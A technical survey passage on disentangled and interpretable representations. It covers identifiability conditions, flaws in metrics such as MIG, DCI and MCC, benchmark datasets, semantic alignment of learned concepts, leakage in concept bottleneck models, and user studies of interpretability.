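Recovery up to an affine map does not give a factorised code, because the 45-degree rotation of size and colour is affine. Rotating the example leaves its first component unchanged, moves the second to (2.83, −1.41), and gives the second variances of 2.5 and a covariance of 1.5. A model can fit the data perfectly by learning this new mixture and a decoder that rotates the code back. The original mixture's lack of symmetries does not prevent this, because the rotation produces a different mixture.

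Recovering single coordinates requires diagonal covariance matrices in both the true mixture and the model, so the factors are independent within each component. This rules out the rotated code, whose second component has a correlation of 1.5/2.5 = 0.6. Some pair of components must also have a different variance ratio for each factor. In the example, the second component has the same variance as the first for size and four times the variance for colour. Each factor is then recovered up to order, scale and shift.

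The factors may be correlated over the whole collection. In the example, the correlation between size and colour is 0.25, because the second component has a higher average for both. Two unrecorded components are enough here, whereas iVAE would need five recorded conditions for two normal factors. In exchange, the decoder has to be piecewise affine.

### How close is this to practice?

Wu's results are theorems about the exact distribution of the data, and Wu did not train a network to test them. The usual VAE objective does not enforce any of the three conditions. The theorem also requires the number of observed values to equal the number of factors, so it does not apply to a photograph with thousands of pixels and a few factors.

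Wu shows that the conditions hold for almost every choice of mixture and decoder if the decoder may be discontinuous at the boundaries between its regions. ReLU networks are continuous, and for continuous decoders Wu only conjectures that violations of the boundary condition become rarer as the number of rules grows.

A mixture can also be so close to symmetric that the guarantee has little practical value. Wu compared two particular decoders for a factor drawn from a mixture of N(−1, 1) and N(1, 1). To pick the right decoder about 84% of the time, a statistical test needed 29 observations when the mixture weights were 0.66 and 0.34, but 29,211 when they were 0.505 and 0.495. These counts are for choosing between two known decoders, which is easier than learning one from scratch.

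### Limits on how factors combine

Other methods restrict the way factors combine in the image. Lachapelle and colleagues study additive decoders, which draw a separate image from each block of coordinates and add the images together:

f(z) = f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) + … ,

where each zᵢ is a block. This suits a scene with two balls, where each block gives the horizontal and vertical position of one ball.

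To see how this excludes mixing, suppose each block has one coordinate and a pixel's brightness is a(z₁) + b(z₂). If the code is rotated by 45 degrees, the effect of one new coordinate on the pixel generally depends on the value of the other, as measured by the mixed second derivative, (b″ − a″)/2. For the rotated decoder to be additive, this derivative must be 0 everywhere. If z₁ and z₂ can vary separately, a″ and b″ must then equal the same constant. A pixel that brightens and then darkens as a ball passes does not meet this condition. But if a and b were both linear, the rotated code would also be additive, which is why the theorem requires the decoders to be sufficiently nonlinear.

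Under this and some milder conditions, perfect reconstruction identifies each block as a unit, even if the factors are correlated and many combinations of them are missing from the data. Lachapelle and colleagues also trained networks on simulated images, where an additive decoder separated the blocks and a non-additive one failed.

The guarantee covers separating the balls from each other, but not separating a ball's horizontal position from its vertical one. It also does not cover two identical balls, because swapping them gives the same image. It does not apply when one object hides part of another, because the image is then no longer a simple sum. Nor does it apply to the size and colour of a single shape, because the picture is not the sum of a "size image" and a "colour image".

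Mechanistic independence, which Matthes, Han and Shen proposed in 2025, brings several such restrictions together. It concerns how factors act on the observation and assumes nothing about their distribution. In Wu's summary, the strictest version requires two factors to affect different pixels. A looser one lets the affected pixels overlap as long as neither set contains the other. Other versions require the mixed derivatives to be zero, as in additive decoders, or the factors to change the image in perpendicular directions. The coloured shapes fail the first two versions because a small change in size affects only pixels at the shape's edge, and a change in colour affects those pixels as well as the interior. The guarantees are also local, so they apply to small regions of the code and not necessarily to all of it.

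Latent quantisation restricts the code instead of the decoder. Hsu and colleagues proposed in 2023 that each coordinate should take only a few learned values, and combined this with strong weight decay, a penalty on large network weights. For example, if size and colour each have ten levels, a factorised code needs ten values per coordinate. A rotated code that stores their sum and difference needs 19 per coordinate, so a limit of ten excludes it. The limit still allows some mixtures, such as a code that stores size in one coordinate and the difference between colour and size, wrapped to lie between 0 and 9, in the other. The method therefore also depends on training favouring a simpler decoder, which weight decay encourages but does not guarantee.

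In 2024, Hsu and colleagues introduced Tripod, which combines quantisation with a penalty on dependence between coordinates and another on the decoder's mixed second derivatives. If the second penalty reached 0, the decoder would be additive with one coordinate per block. Neither latent quantisation nor Tripod comes with a theorem that a perfect fit recovers the factors.

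## How far can the scores be trusted?

The evidence for most methods so far consists of scores such as MIG and DCI, computed from the known factors of synthetic images. A high score does not always mean that the code is factorised. Suppose size and colour are independent and take two values each, and a code stores both in one coordinate with four values while its other coordinate is noise. The first coordinate determines both factors and the second carries no information about either, so the MIG is 1, but DCI disentanglement would be 0. *Robust Disentanglement of a Few Factors at a Time* (2020) reports DCI disentanglement alongside MIG because MIG has this weakness.

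### A correct code with a low score

MIG can also be too low. Suppose half the shapes in a collection are large and half are red, but 90% are either large and red or small and blue. Size and colour each have 1 bit of uncertainty, and knowing one gives 0.53 bits of information about the other.

A perfectly factorised code has one coordinate for size and one for colour. The size coordinate gives 1 bit about size and the colour coordinate gives 0.53 bits, so the gap is 0.47. The gap for colour is the same, so the mutual information gap (MIG) is 0.47 even though the code separates the two factors perfectly. *Causal Flow-based Variational Auto-Encoder for Disentangled Causal Representation Learning* (2023) describes this flaw in general terms.

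A mixed code can score higher. It keeps the size coordinate, but its other coordinate records whether the shape is of a common type (large red or small blue) or a rare one. Large and small shapes are equally likely to be of a common type, as are red and blue ones, so this coordinate alone carries no information about either factor. The gap is 1 for size and 0.53 for colour, which gives a MIG of 0.77, even though changing only the size coordinate turns a large red shape into a small blue one.

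Shu and colleagues' consistency test ranks the two codes correctly. In the factorised code, the colour stays the same whenever its coordinate does. In the mixed code, holding the second coordinate at "common type" and redrawing the size from those that occur with that type changes the colour half the time. The correlation affects how often each size comes up, but not whether the colour changes.

Scores for imperfect codes are less clear-cut, even when they rely on fixing or changing factors. According to *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), scores based on consistency are not strongly correlated with scores based on restrictiveness, although in theory the two should be equivalent.

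When researchers can choose the test images, a simpler remedy is to compute the scores on uncorrelated samples, as *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (2022) does for models trained on correlated data. If all four kinds of shape are equally common in the test set, the factorised code has a MIG of 1 and the mixed code 0.5. Testing on uncorrelated samples does not solve the problem of averaging over many factors. Träuble and colleagues found that DCI revealed the mixing when they computed it for the two correlated factors alone, while the other scores showed little or no trend.

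Almudévar and Ortega (2024), in *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation*, propose two scores that tolerate correlation. Minimality is the share of a coordinate's information about the image that concerns its best-matching factor. It is 1 if the coordinate says nothing more about the image once that factor is known. Sufficiency is the share of a factor's uncertainty that its best coordinate removes. Neither subtracts the second-best match, which is the step that lowers the MIG of a correct code. The two codes compare as follows:

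| Score | Factorised code | Mixed code |
|---|---|---|
| MIG, correlated images | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| MIG, uncorrelated images | 1 | 0.50 |
| Minimality, correlated images | 1 | 0.50 |
| Sufficiency, correlated images | 1 | 0.77 |

Almudévar and Ortega also tested the scores on trained encoders. Sufficiency was the most reliable guide to how well a predictor could recover a factor from a single coordinate, even when the factors were correlated. But sufficiency measures nearly the same thing by definition, so the result is weak evidence that the score is useful for other tasks.

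### Testing the scores on artificial codes

In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) examined when common scores fail. Of the 62 papers they found on nonlinear ICA and causal representation learning from 2020 to 2025, 25 relied on the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), 9 on R² and 2 on DCI. MCC pairs each factor with a different coordinate so that the average absolute correlation is as high as possible, and reports that average. R² is the share of the factors' variance that a predictor can explain from the whole code.

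They trained no encoders. Instead they drew values for the factors and computed codes from them by formula, usually with five factors and 1,000 samples. The quality of each code was therefore known, and a wrong score could not be the result of poor training. They found the following failures:

| Situation | MCC | DCI disentanglement | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated factors | Too high for some mixed codes | Near 0 even for moderately mixed codes | Stable |
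| Factors missing from the code | 1 even if nine of ten are missing | Conflicting results | Falls with each missing factor |
| More coordinates than factors | Too low if a factor is spread over several coordinates | Too high for linear mixtures | Too low for some nonlinear codes |
| Random code, few samples | Far too high | Somewhat too high | Near 0 |

To see how correlation affects MCC, take a code with coordinates z₁ + 0.5z₂ and 0.5z₁ + z₂, where the factors have variance 1 and correlation ρ. Its MCC is

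(1 + 0.5ρ)/√(1.25 + ρ).

The MCC is 0.89 for independent factors and 0.98 for ρ = 0.8, although the code mixes the factors in the same way in both cases. It approaches 1 as the correlation approaches 1 or −1, as Joshi and colleagues state for linearly mixed codes, but this is not true of every mixture. For the code that rotates size and colour by 45 degrees, the MCC is 0.71 for independent factors and 0.63 for ρ = 0.8, and it approaches 0.5 as ρ approaches 1. Träuble and colleagues found that models trained on correlated factors often learn such sum-and-difference codes, so in practice correlation can distort the MCC in either direction.

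MCC does not reflect missing factors because it averages only over matched pairs. The paper proves that missing factors should not lower DCI disentanglement, but the score falls steadily in one of its experiments.

Some factors can be left out without losing information. In an electrical circuit, for example, a resistor's temperature determines its resistance, and the current and resistance together determine the voltage. R² and DCI detected redundant factors that depended on one other factor, but no score detected those that depended on two. A predictor that learned to multiply current by resistance would recover the voltage, so this failure may be due to the predictors used.

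Extra coordinates distort the scores of the circular codes used in symmetry-based methods. When Joshi and colleagues encoded each factor by its sine and cosine, MCC was about 0.85, even though the two numbers together determine the factor exactly. With ten coordinates per factor, it fell to about 0.65. For linear mixtures, DCI disentanglement rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 coordinates per factor to 0.80 with ten, even though the code had not improved.

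A random code can score well because MCC uses the best of many chance correlations. With m coordinates and n samples, a random code's expected MCC is at least roughly √(2 ln m / n), which is 0.20 for activations with 4,096 coordinates and 400 texts. Joshi and colleagues call MCC unreliable when m/n exceeds 0.1, but their formula does not depend on that ratio alone. At m/n = 0.5, the formula gives 0.48 for 10 coordinates and 20 samples, and 0.05 for 4,000 coordinates and 8,000 samples.

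They recommend reporting the score of a random code with the same numbers of coordinates, factors and samples, which avoids this difficulty. They also advise stating whether the factors are correlated and whether the code has as many coordinates as there are factors. If those two numbers match and the factors are independent, they consider all three scores reliable. If the code has extra coordinates, they recommend using several scores and comparing the code with one of matching size.

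For correlated factors, they prefer R². But R² measures whether the information is present, not whether the factors are separate. It is also 1 for the rotated code, because a linear predictor can undo the rotation. In their tests, T-MEX, a newer score based on conditional independence, stayed near 1 for a perfect code at any correlation, while MIG fell from about 0.8 to 0.2. However, T-MEX had problems with missing factors and extra coordinates.

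Researchers also disagree about how a score should respond when the correlation between the factors changes. Joshi and colleagues want the score of a fixed encoder to stay the same. Almudévar and Ortega want the score of a partly mixed code to rise with the correlation, because more of the information in each coordinate is then about its own factor. Their view suits someone who wants to predict factors in the same population, but anyone who wants to change one factor at a time needs a score that does not improve merely because the factors usually change together.

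### Which transformations leave a measurement unchanged?

A similar problem affects measurements on language models. The linear representation hypothesis is roughly that these models represent concepts as directions in their activations. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) argues that this is a family of different claims, because researchers seldom say when two sets of activations count as the same representation.

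On their account, a claim must specify four things: a group of transformations that change only the description, the kind of object measured (such as a direction or a subspace), the procedure that finds it, and the property claimed for it. The procedure must be equivariant, and the property must stay the same under every transformation in the group. For example, the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, so their cosine is 0. Doubling the first coordinate turns them into (2, 1) and (2, −1), whose cosine is 0.6. A claim about cosines therefore makes sense only if the group excludes such stretching.

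In a language model's attention layers, each token (a word or part of a word) has a vector called a key, which the model compares with another vector, the query, by taking their dot product. If we double the first coordinate of every key and halve that of every query, the dot products stay the same, so the model computes the same function, but the cosines between keys change. KeyDiff, a method for saving memory, uses these cosines to choose which stored keys to discard, so it could discard different tokens in two versions of a model that behave identically. Yao and colleagues do not dispute that KeyDiff works, but they argue that the cosines cannot explain why. They propose measuring how much the dot products change on average when one key replaces another.

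They discuss two groups of transformations in sparse dictionary learning, the method behind sparse autoencoders. The first acts on the activations. If the activations are stretched, the encoder and dictionary can adjust so that every code stays the same. But stretching changes the usual reconstruction error, which is a squared distance, so training may then produce a different dictionary. Only transformations that preserve distances leave the error unchanged. The second group acts on the codes. Any invertible mixing of the code leaves the reconstruction unchanged if the dictionary undoes it. A penalty on each coordinate's size reduces this freedom to reordering the coordinates and changing their signs. The individual directions in the dictionary therefore depend on the penalty as well as on the activations.

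Yao and colleagues accept that a trained model's cosines are facts about that model, since it has particular weights. But they say that a broader conclusion requires evidence that the cosines are stable across training runs. Their argument is conceptual, and they do not measure how often published conclusions would change.

Most guarantees allow each coordinate to be any monotonic function of its factor, but the usual version of the mean correlation coefficient (MCC) measures linear correlation, so it can be below 1 for a perfectly factorised code. For example, if each coordinate is the cube of a standard normal factor, the usual MCC is only 0.77, while a version based on rank correlation gives 1.

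### What the standard images leave out

Most of the image experiments use dSprites, Shapes3D, MPI3D, Cars3D or SmallNORB. Dittadi, Träuble and colleagues (2020), in *On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings*, point out that the factors in all five datasets are perfectly independent. Except in SmallNORB, the images are only 64 pixels wide and no object hides another. The scenes are also static, so an agent cannot act in them.

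These data sets are still in use. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching* (2026) calls Cars3D, Shapes3D and a version of MPI3D standard, while *Denoising Multi-Beta VAE* (2025) calls the same three "toy datasets". Some researchers add correlations between factors to these data sets. In *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025), the DCI score on Shapes3D fell from 0.84 to about 0.80 when up to three pairs of factors were correlated, but scores varied by more than that between runs.

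Dittadi and colleagues made a harder data set of a million simulated images, in which a robot finger with three joints moves a cube. The finger can hide the cube, and some combinations of factors are impossible because the two would collide. With the network from the 2019 experiment, no model captured all seven factors. The cube's rotation and the lowest joint were the hardest to capture, probably because they change few pixels.

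Dittadi and colleagues then trained 1,080 β-VAEs with a much deeper network, some on single images and some on pairs that differed in one factor. Of the models trained on pairs, 29% had a DCI score above 0.99, while those trained without pairs learned codes that mixed the factors. The DCI and MIG scores agreed with what the researchers saw when they changed one coordinate at a time. The best models also generated impossible scenes, in which the fingertip passed through the cube. Realistic detail did not prevent factorisation here, but the simulator supplied ideal pairs.

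Results on a newer benchmark are much worse. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *CausalVerse*, simulated 24 scenes, including robots, traffic and physical processes, with between 3 and roughly 100 variables each. On three of the physical scenes, the average scores were:

| Method | MCC | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the true factors | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Changing conditions | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Contrastive learning | 0.43 | 0.97 |
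| Several views | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| Mechanism sparsity | 0.26 | 0.32 |

R² alone overstates how well contrastive learning solves the problem, because its code contains almost all the information about the factors but its coordinates do not match them one to one. The theory behind contrastive learning and the method based on several views guarantees only that they recover blocks of factors, so a low MCC does not contradict it. Nonlinear rescaling may also lower the MCC of every method except the one trained on the true values.

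The scenes also violated the methods' assumptions. The method based on changing conditions needs more than twice as many conditions as factors, but it had only four conditions. When Chen and colleagues generated a version of one scene with enough conditions, the method's MCC clearly improved. Video was harder still, and on two video scenes, none of five methods that use time order, including time-contrastive learning and iVAE, had an MCC above 0.26. These scenes are also simulations, without the sensor noise of real cameras.

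## Do the learned factors match the concepts people use?

A program that draws coloured shapes may store each colour as amounts of red, green and blue light, while people describe the colours by hue and brightness. A method could recover the program's three numbers perfectly and still produce a code that people find hard to read. Obtaining factors that people can name and use, called semantic alignment, is therefore a separate aim from recovering the factors that generated the data.

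*Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) gives the example of a ripe apple. Biological processes in the tree cause its appearance, but most people know nothing about them and judge ripeness by redness. The right concepts also depend on the person. A doctor can use an explanation that mentions "intraepithelial" tissue, but most patients cannot.

### Names and units

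Most guarantees leave the order and scaling of the recovered factors undetermined. A coordinate that captures size perfectly might be the fourth of six and have the value 0.7 for a shape 20 pixels wide. Comparing two shapes known to differ only in size shows which coordinate represents size and whether higher values mean larger shapes. If the coordinate is a linear function of width, two shapes of known width also give the scale. If the function is an unknown curve, finding it takes more labels, because each label gives only one point on the curve.

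A code that mixes the concepts would need many more labels than these. Marconato and colleagues consider concepts that each have two values. If every concept has its own coordinate, changing the concepts one at a time is enough to match them to coordinates, so ten concepts take ten changes. If the code mixes the concepts in an arbitrary reversible way, matching may take an example of every combination of values, or 1,024 examples for ten concepts.

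Once labels exist, a program can match learned coordinates to the labelled factors, and Barami and colleagues describe two ways to do it. One uses a predictor for each labelled factor, as DCI does. The other swaps some coordinates between two samples, decodes the results, and uses a pretrained classifier to detect which factor changed. On one video model, automatic matching raised the scores on two tasks from 0.69 to 0.70 and from 0.67 to 0.71, and saved people from matching by hand.

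A method that names variables from data cannot tell them apart if they behave the same way in that data. *How Causality Bridges the Semantic Gap* (2026) presents a method that generates names for unnamed variables using their relations to named ones. In a recording of a car driving straight ahead, the speed channels had a correlation of 1.00, and the method gave two of the three unnamed channels the same name.

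### Yaw, pitch and roll

Symmetry groups divide according to algebra, which does not always follow ordinary speech. Rotations in three dimensions are the clearest case. Place a model aeroplane on a table with its nose pointing away from you, and define two quarter turns about axes that stay fixed in the room:

- Turn A rotates the aeroplane about the line that points away from you, so that its left side goes to the top and its roof goes to the right.
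- Turn B rotates it about the vertical, so that whatever points away from you swings to the left.

The result depends on the order:

| Order | Direction of the nose | Direction of the roof |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | Left | Away from you |
| B, then A | Up | Right |

In a direct product, transformations from different component groups act independently, so their order does not matter. Turns A and B therefore cannot belong to different components. Choosing other axes does not help, because the group of all 3D rotations is not a direct product of smaller groups. Higgins and colleagues conclude that a code for orientation needs one block that responds to rotations about every axis. Quessard and colleagues' model learned such a block from pictures of a teapot.

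Pilots nevertheless describe an orientation by its yaw (heading), pitch (how far the nose points up) and roll (how far the wings tilt). These three angles determine the orientation, given an agreed order of turns, but rotations do not change them independently. If a level aeroplane points away from you, a small turn about the same axis as A changes only its roll. If the aeroplane points left, the same turn increases its pitch.

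A person may find yaw, pitch and roll easier to read than a block of coordinates with no individual meaning. If a graphics program has a separate control for each angle, they are also three factors of variation. Someone with change pairs for each angle could train a model to give each angle its own coordinate, as long as the pitch stays well below 90 degrees, because at 90 degrees yaw and roll become the same turn. Such a code would still not meet the definition based on symmetries.

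### Hue, tomatoes and kinds of object

Hue forms a circle, so a linear symmetry-based code represents it by a cosine and a sine, like each axis of the wrapped grid. This code is better suited to prediction than to being read by people. Yellow, at 60 degrees, has the code (0.50, 0.87), and neither number describes a colour by itself. Changing the first number to 1 and keeping the second gives (1, 0.87), which is off the circle and corresponds to no hue. Higgins and colleagues also allow any rotation of the axes inside a block, so the two coordinates of a position block need not be horizontal and vertical.

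When a model learns from pairs of examples, the person who collects them influences what counts as one factor. Suppose someone photographs the same tomatoes a week apart, and they grow and redden together. These pairs give the model no reason to separate size from colour, because a single coordinate for ripeness would explain both changes. Another collector might pair tomatoes of equal size but different colour, which would separate the two. A shopper might prefer the single ripeness coordinate, while a plant breeder might want size and colour kept apart.

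Many everyday concepts don't correspond to any reversible transformation. An apple remains an apple when someone moves or rotates it, so Higgins and colleagues treat the kind of object as a property that symmetries leave unchanged. One could invent a cycle that turns apples into chairs, chairs into dogs, and dogs into apples, but the order would be arbitrary, and no real process makes these changes.

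Kinds of object also form hierarchies, since a spaniel is a dog and a dog is an animal. *Abstraction Alignment* (2024) compares what models learn with such written hierarchies. In a study with clinical experts, the comparison showed that the hierarchy in a medical data set differed from the one people expected a model to learn. An official vocabulary may therefore not match the concepts its users have in mind.

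### Alignment as the transfer of names

Marconato and colleagues define alignment through an imagined test. A person has a knob for each of their own concepts and a display of the machine's coordinates. The person turns one knob and watches the display. If they can tell which coordinate responds and how, they can give it the name of the concept. This works if the code meets two conditions:

1. **No mixing.** Each coordinate depends on only one concept, so it stays the same while that concept does, whatever happens to the others.
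2. **A consistent direction.** Raising the concept always raises the coordinate on average, or always lowers it.

Each coordinate has the form Mⱼ = μⱼ(G_π(j), Nⱼ), where π(j) is the concept that belongs to coordinate j, Nⱼ is noise, and μⱼ is monotonic on average. Marconato and colleagues prove that the first condition is equivalent to a standard definition of a factorised code, so alignment is the stronger requirement.

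Suppose shapes have widths of 10, 20, 30 or 40 pixels, and the size coordinate for these widths is 3, 1, 4 and 2 respectively. The coordinate depends only on width and determines it exactly. But raising the coordinate from 1 to 2 widens the shape from 20 to 40 pixels, and raising it to 3 shrinks the shape to 10. A person could not predict the effect of a change without a table. This problem mainly concerns factors with discrete values, because if a factor varies continuously over an interval, any continuous one-to-one coordinate for it is monotonic.

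A weaker version applies to whole blocks and allows mixing within a block if the map from concepts to coordinates is reversible and simple enough for a person to anticipate. For example, a block could hold the cosine and sine of a hue, or a position in rotated axes. Marconato and colleagues have no formal test for "simple enough", which depends on the person, but they suggest measuring it in user studies. They also expect problems if a block combines unrelated concepts, such as the shape of a nose and the colour of the sky.

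Concepts may also influence one another. Heating a piece of metal changes its colour, so a person who changes the temperature expects the colour coordinate to change too. In an aligned code it does, because the change is visible in the image. But if the machine also has its own causal model in which temperature has no effect on colour, it will predict the wrong result of heating the metal, even though every coordinate has the right name.

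Marconato and colleagues do not claim that alignment guarantees understanding, since people can still misread an explanation when they are distracted or have too much to take in. Alignment also does not have to be perfect. For example, an explanation of why an apple is ripe requires only the concepts it mentions to be aligned.

In *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) build on this work and argue that shared meanings are one of four requirements for interpretability. The other three are that the user can predict the model's output, that the model keeps only information relevant to the task, and that its reasoning takes a form the user can follow. A model with perfectly named concepts could fail the last requirement by combining them in a formula that nobody can work through. Checking every input is impossible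 even for black-and-white images of 10 by 10 pixels, because there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, of them. Reducing the image to a few concepts makes the check more manageable. Barbiero and colleagues acknowledge that the sufficiency of the four requirements is a hypothesis.

*A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026), which compares the representations of different models, suggests that "aligned" can mean several things. It finds that being able to translate one representation into another does not reliably make their concepts agree. On real data, two sets of concepts can also match in their overall distributions without matching on individual inputs.

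### Training on the concepts themselves

The opposite approach starts with concepts people already use. In a concept bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, one network predicts concepts that people have labelled, such as a bird's wing colour and beak shape. A second part, usually linear, predicts the species from these concept scores. The scores and their weights serve as the explanation. A person who notices that the beak score is wrong can correct it and get a new prediction.

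The factors get their names from labels, and obtaining these labels is the first difficulty. Crowd workers can label features such as fur, but experts must label medical images. Marconato and colleagues warn that annotations from online collections or language models can leave out a necessary concept or combine different people's meanings of the same word. They suggest training the model on general annotations first, then adjusting it with a few from the person who will use it.

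Accuracy may also drop, because the second part can use only the listed concepts. Some designs therefore let information about the image bypass the concepts, but then the concept scores no longer fully explain the answer.

### Leakage

Even without a bypass, concept scores can contain information beyond the concepts themselves, which researchers call leakage. For example, a model might have to distinguish cats from dogs using only scores for "has fur" and "has a tail". The true concepts barely help, because nearly all cats and dogs have both. However, the scores are continuous, so they can also encode the species. If cats get a fur score of 0.90 and dogs get 0.97, both scores correctly indicate fur, but the second part of the model can tell the animals apart by checking whether the score is above 0.94.

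Correcting the concepts then makes the model worse. If a person sets every fur score to 1, the scores no longer distinguish cats from dogs. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes this effect and measures leakage as the amount by which a model's accuracy exceeds the best possible accuracy with the true concepts.

Marconato and colleagues describe an experiment on dSprites in which leakage occurs despite full labels. The experimenters train a network on labels for shape and size, using images with the figure always in the centre, and then freeze it. A predictor given only the network's shape and size scores must then tell whether a figure is nearer the top-right or the bottom-left corner. It does better than chance, even though neither shape nor size indicates position. The training images had no off-centre figures, so the network was never trained to ignore position.

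Marconato and colleagues prove that there is no leakage if the concept scores contain no information about factors outside the list. They also claim the converse, but the data-processing inequality they rely on supports only the first claim. If the scores reveal a figure's vertical position and the task depends only on its horizontal position, the measured leakage is zero even though the scores contain information about a factor outside the list. A test with a single task can therefore miss unwanted information.

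*Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a measure called concept-task leakage:

max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y)),

where I is mutual information, H(y) is the uncertainty of the answer y, c is the true concept and ĉ its predicted score. With equal numbers of cats and dogs, the fur score above has a leakage of 1, because it determines the animal while the true concept says nothing about it. Inter-concept leakage similarly measures how much more two scores reveal about each other than the true concepts do.

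*Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports measures of both kinds for four designs, each trained once:

| Design | Concept-task leakage | Inter-concept leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck model | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embedding model (several numbers per concept) | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| ProbCBM (a probability distribution per concept) | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| ECBM (scores how well concepts and answers fit together) | 0.002 | 0.000 |

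The two designs with richer descriptions of each concept leak more than the ordinary model. ECBM predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts, so its low leakage figures are not evidence that the bottleneck works.

Researchers disagree about the cause. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) lists two compatible proposals. One is that the list of concepts is too short, so training pushes the remaining useful information into the existing scores. The other is that the concepts are entangled inside the network, which is close to Marconato and colleagues' view. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) makes the broader point that these models do not restrict the information in their scores. Passing on only a yes or no for each concept would prevent the model from using the continuous scores to carry extra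 information, but in the example it would also leave the model unable to tell cats from dogs.

A gentler remedy is to penalise surplus information during training. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that such a penalty gave the lowest leakage of the methods compared, even with a large share of the concepts removed. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) cautions that forcing a model to rely on its concepts alone can substantially reduce its accuracy. Leakage does little harm to someone who only wants predictions, but it misleads anyone who reads the concept scores as an explanation or corrects them.

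If the list of concepts is too short, the best solution may be to find the missing one. Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Concept frustration* with a traveller who believes the Earth is flat and navigates by the distances to the two poles. On the surface, getting closer to one pole means getting further from the other. If the traveller descends below the surface, they get closer to both, which they cannot explain without the concept of depth.

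Their method looks for similar contradictions between the directions of the known concepts in a network's activations and the directions that a sparse autoencoder finds without labels. A contradiction exists if two known concepts oppose each other but both relate in the same way to a third direction. They simulated 50 round and 50 flat worlds. Contradictions were stronger in the round worlds when they weighted each direction by its effect on the model's prediction (p = 0.005), but they found no clear difference when they compared plain angles (p = 0.12). The method can reveal that a concept is missing, but a person still has to work out what it is.

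### Right answers from wrong concepts

Because concept labels are expensive, some systems learn from final answers and known rules instead. A network predicts the concepts from the image, and a fixed rule derives the answer. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) gives the example of a car that must stop for a red light or a pedestrian. A network that swaps the two concepts still stops at all the right times, so its training error does not rise. This is a reasoning shortcut, in which the system gets the right answers from the wrong concepts. The car would fail if a new rule required it to sound its horn only for pedestrians.

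Addition provides another common test. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) describes the standard task, in which a network sees two handwritten digits and learns only from their sum. A small version shows how shortcuts arise and disappear. Suppose that the digits run from 0 to 3 and that the network always reads images of the same digit in the same way:

| Pairs in the training data | Readings that give every sum correctly |
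|---|---|
| 0 with 3, 1 with 2 | 16 |
| The same, and 0 with 1 | 2 |
| The same, and 0 with 2 | 1 |

The first two pairs, 0 with 3 and 1 with 2, only require the network's readings of each pair to sum to 3, so several wrong readings also fit. More images of these pairs would not have ruled any of them out. Adding the pair of 0 and 1 leaves the correct reading and one that swaps 0 with 1 and 2 with 3. The last pair rules out the swap, which would give 1 + 3 = 4 instead of 2. One image labelled "0" would also have ruled out the swap.

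*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the constraints. Rotating normal factors creates a similar problem, because it also changes the concepts but not the data that the model has to match. Ruling out swaps of two concepts does not always rule out shortcuts, because a shortcut can permute three or more concepts in a cycle. The paper also proves that deciding whether a problem is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no known method does it efficiently in every case.

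A network can have a shortcut without leaking any information, so a leakage test may miss the shortcut, but checking the concepts against labels detects it. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) distinguishes models that fix the meaning of their concepts during training from those whose concepts people interpret afterwards, such as sparse autoencoders. If nobody checks the meanings at either stage, correct answers are weak evidence that the concepts are right.

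### Tests with people

Scores such as DCI do not measure whether people can use a code. To find out, Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, gave participants a slider for each coordinate, a starting image and a target image. Participants had to move the sliders until the two images agreed by at least 90%, and could skip a question after 30 seconds of trying. Besides dSprites, the study used Sinelines, a set of curves that each add a straight line to a wave. For each data set, 15 online workers tried three models, with five questions per model:

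| Data set | Model | DCI | MIG | Questions solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Autoencoder | 0.14 | 0.03 | 15% |
| dSprites | VAE | 0.40 | 0.09 | 51% |
| dSprites | True factors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 75% |
| Sinelines | Autoencoder | 0.21 | 0.03 | 34% |
| Sinelines | VAE | 0.40 | 0.15 | 63% |
| Sinelines | True factors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 83% |

People solved more questions with more factorised codes, but codes with the same score could differ in difficulty. The VAEs for dSprites and Sinelines both have a DCI of 0.40, yet participants rated the dSprites one much harder, at 6.2 compared with 4.1 on a scale from 1 to 7. One person who thought aloud while using the dSprites VAE noticed that two sliders moved the figure diagonally. The Sinelines VAE had separate coordinates for slope and height, which another participant soon recognised.

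The results also depended on the design of the test. In a simpler task, participants saw example images and judged whether one hidden coordinate was low, medium or high. On Sinelines, they were right 81% of the time with the autoencoder but only 65% with the true factors. Participants who thought aloud said they had matched pictures without trying to understand the coordinates. For angles, accuracy with the true factors fell to nearly 33%, the rate for guessing, because a rotation close to 0 degrees looks the same as one close to 360.

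Ross and colleagues then used handwritten digits, with 15 participants per model and a required agreement of 75%. Participants solved 38% of questions with an autoencoder, 40% with a VAE, 62% with a β-TCVAE, and 73% with a β-TCVAE that had also learned from digit labels. The model with labels did best even though it could produce a wider range of images than the plain β-TCVAE, so its result was not due to participants having a smaller range to search. The study excluded people who solved none of the seven questions, so the results probably understate how hard the worst models were. With ten coordinates, only 42% of those who tried the autoencoder remained after this exclusion, compared with 88% for the model with labels.

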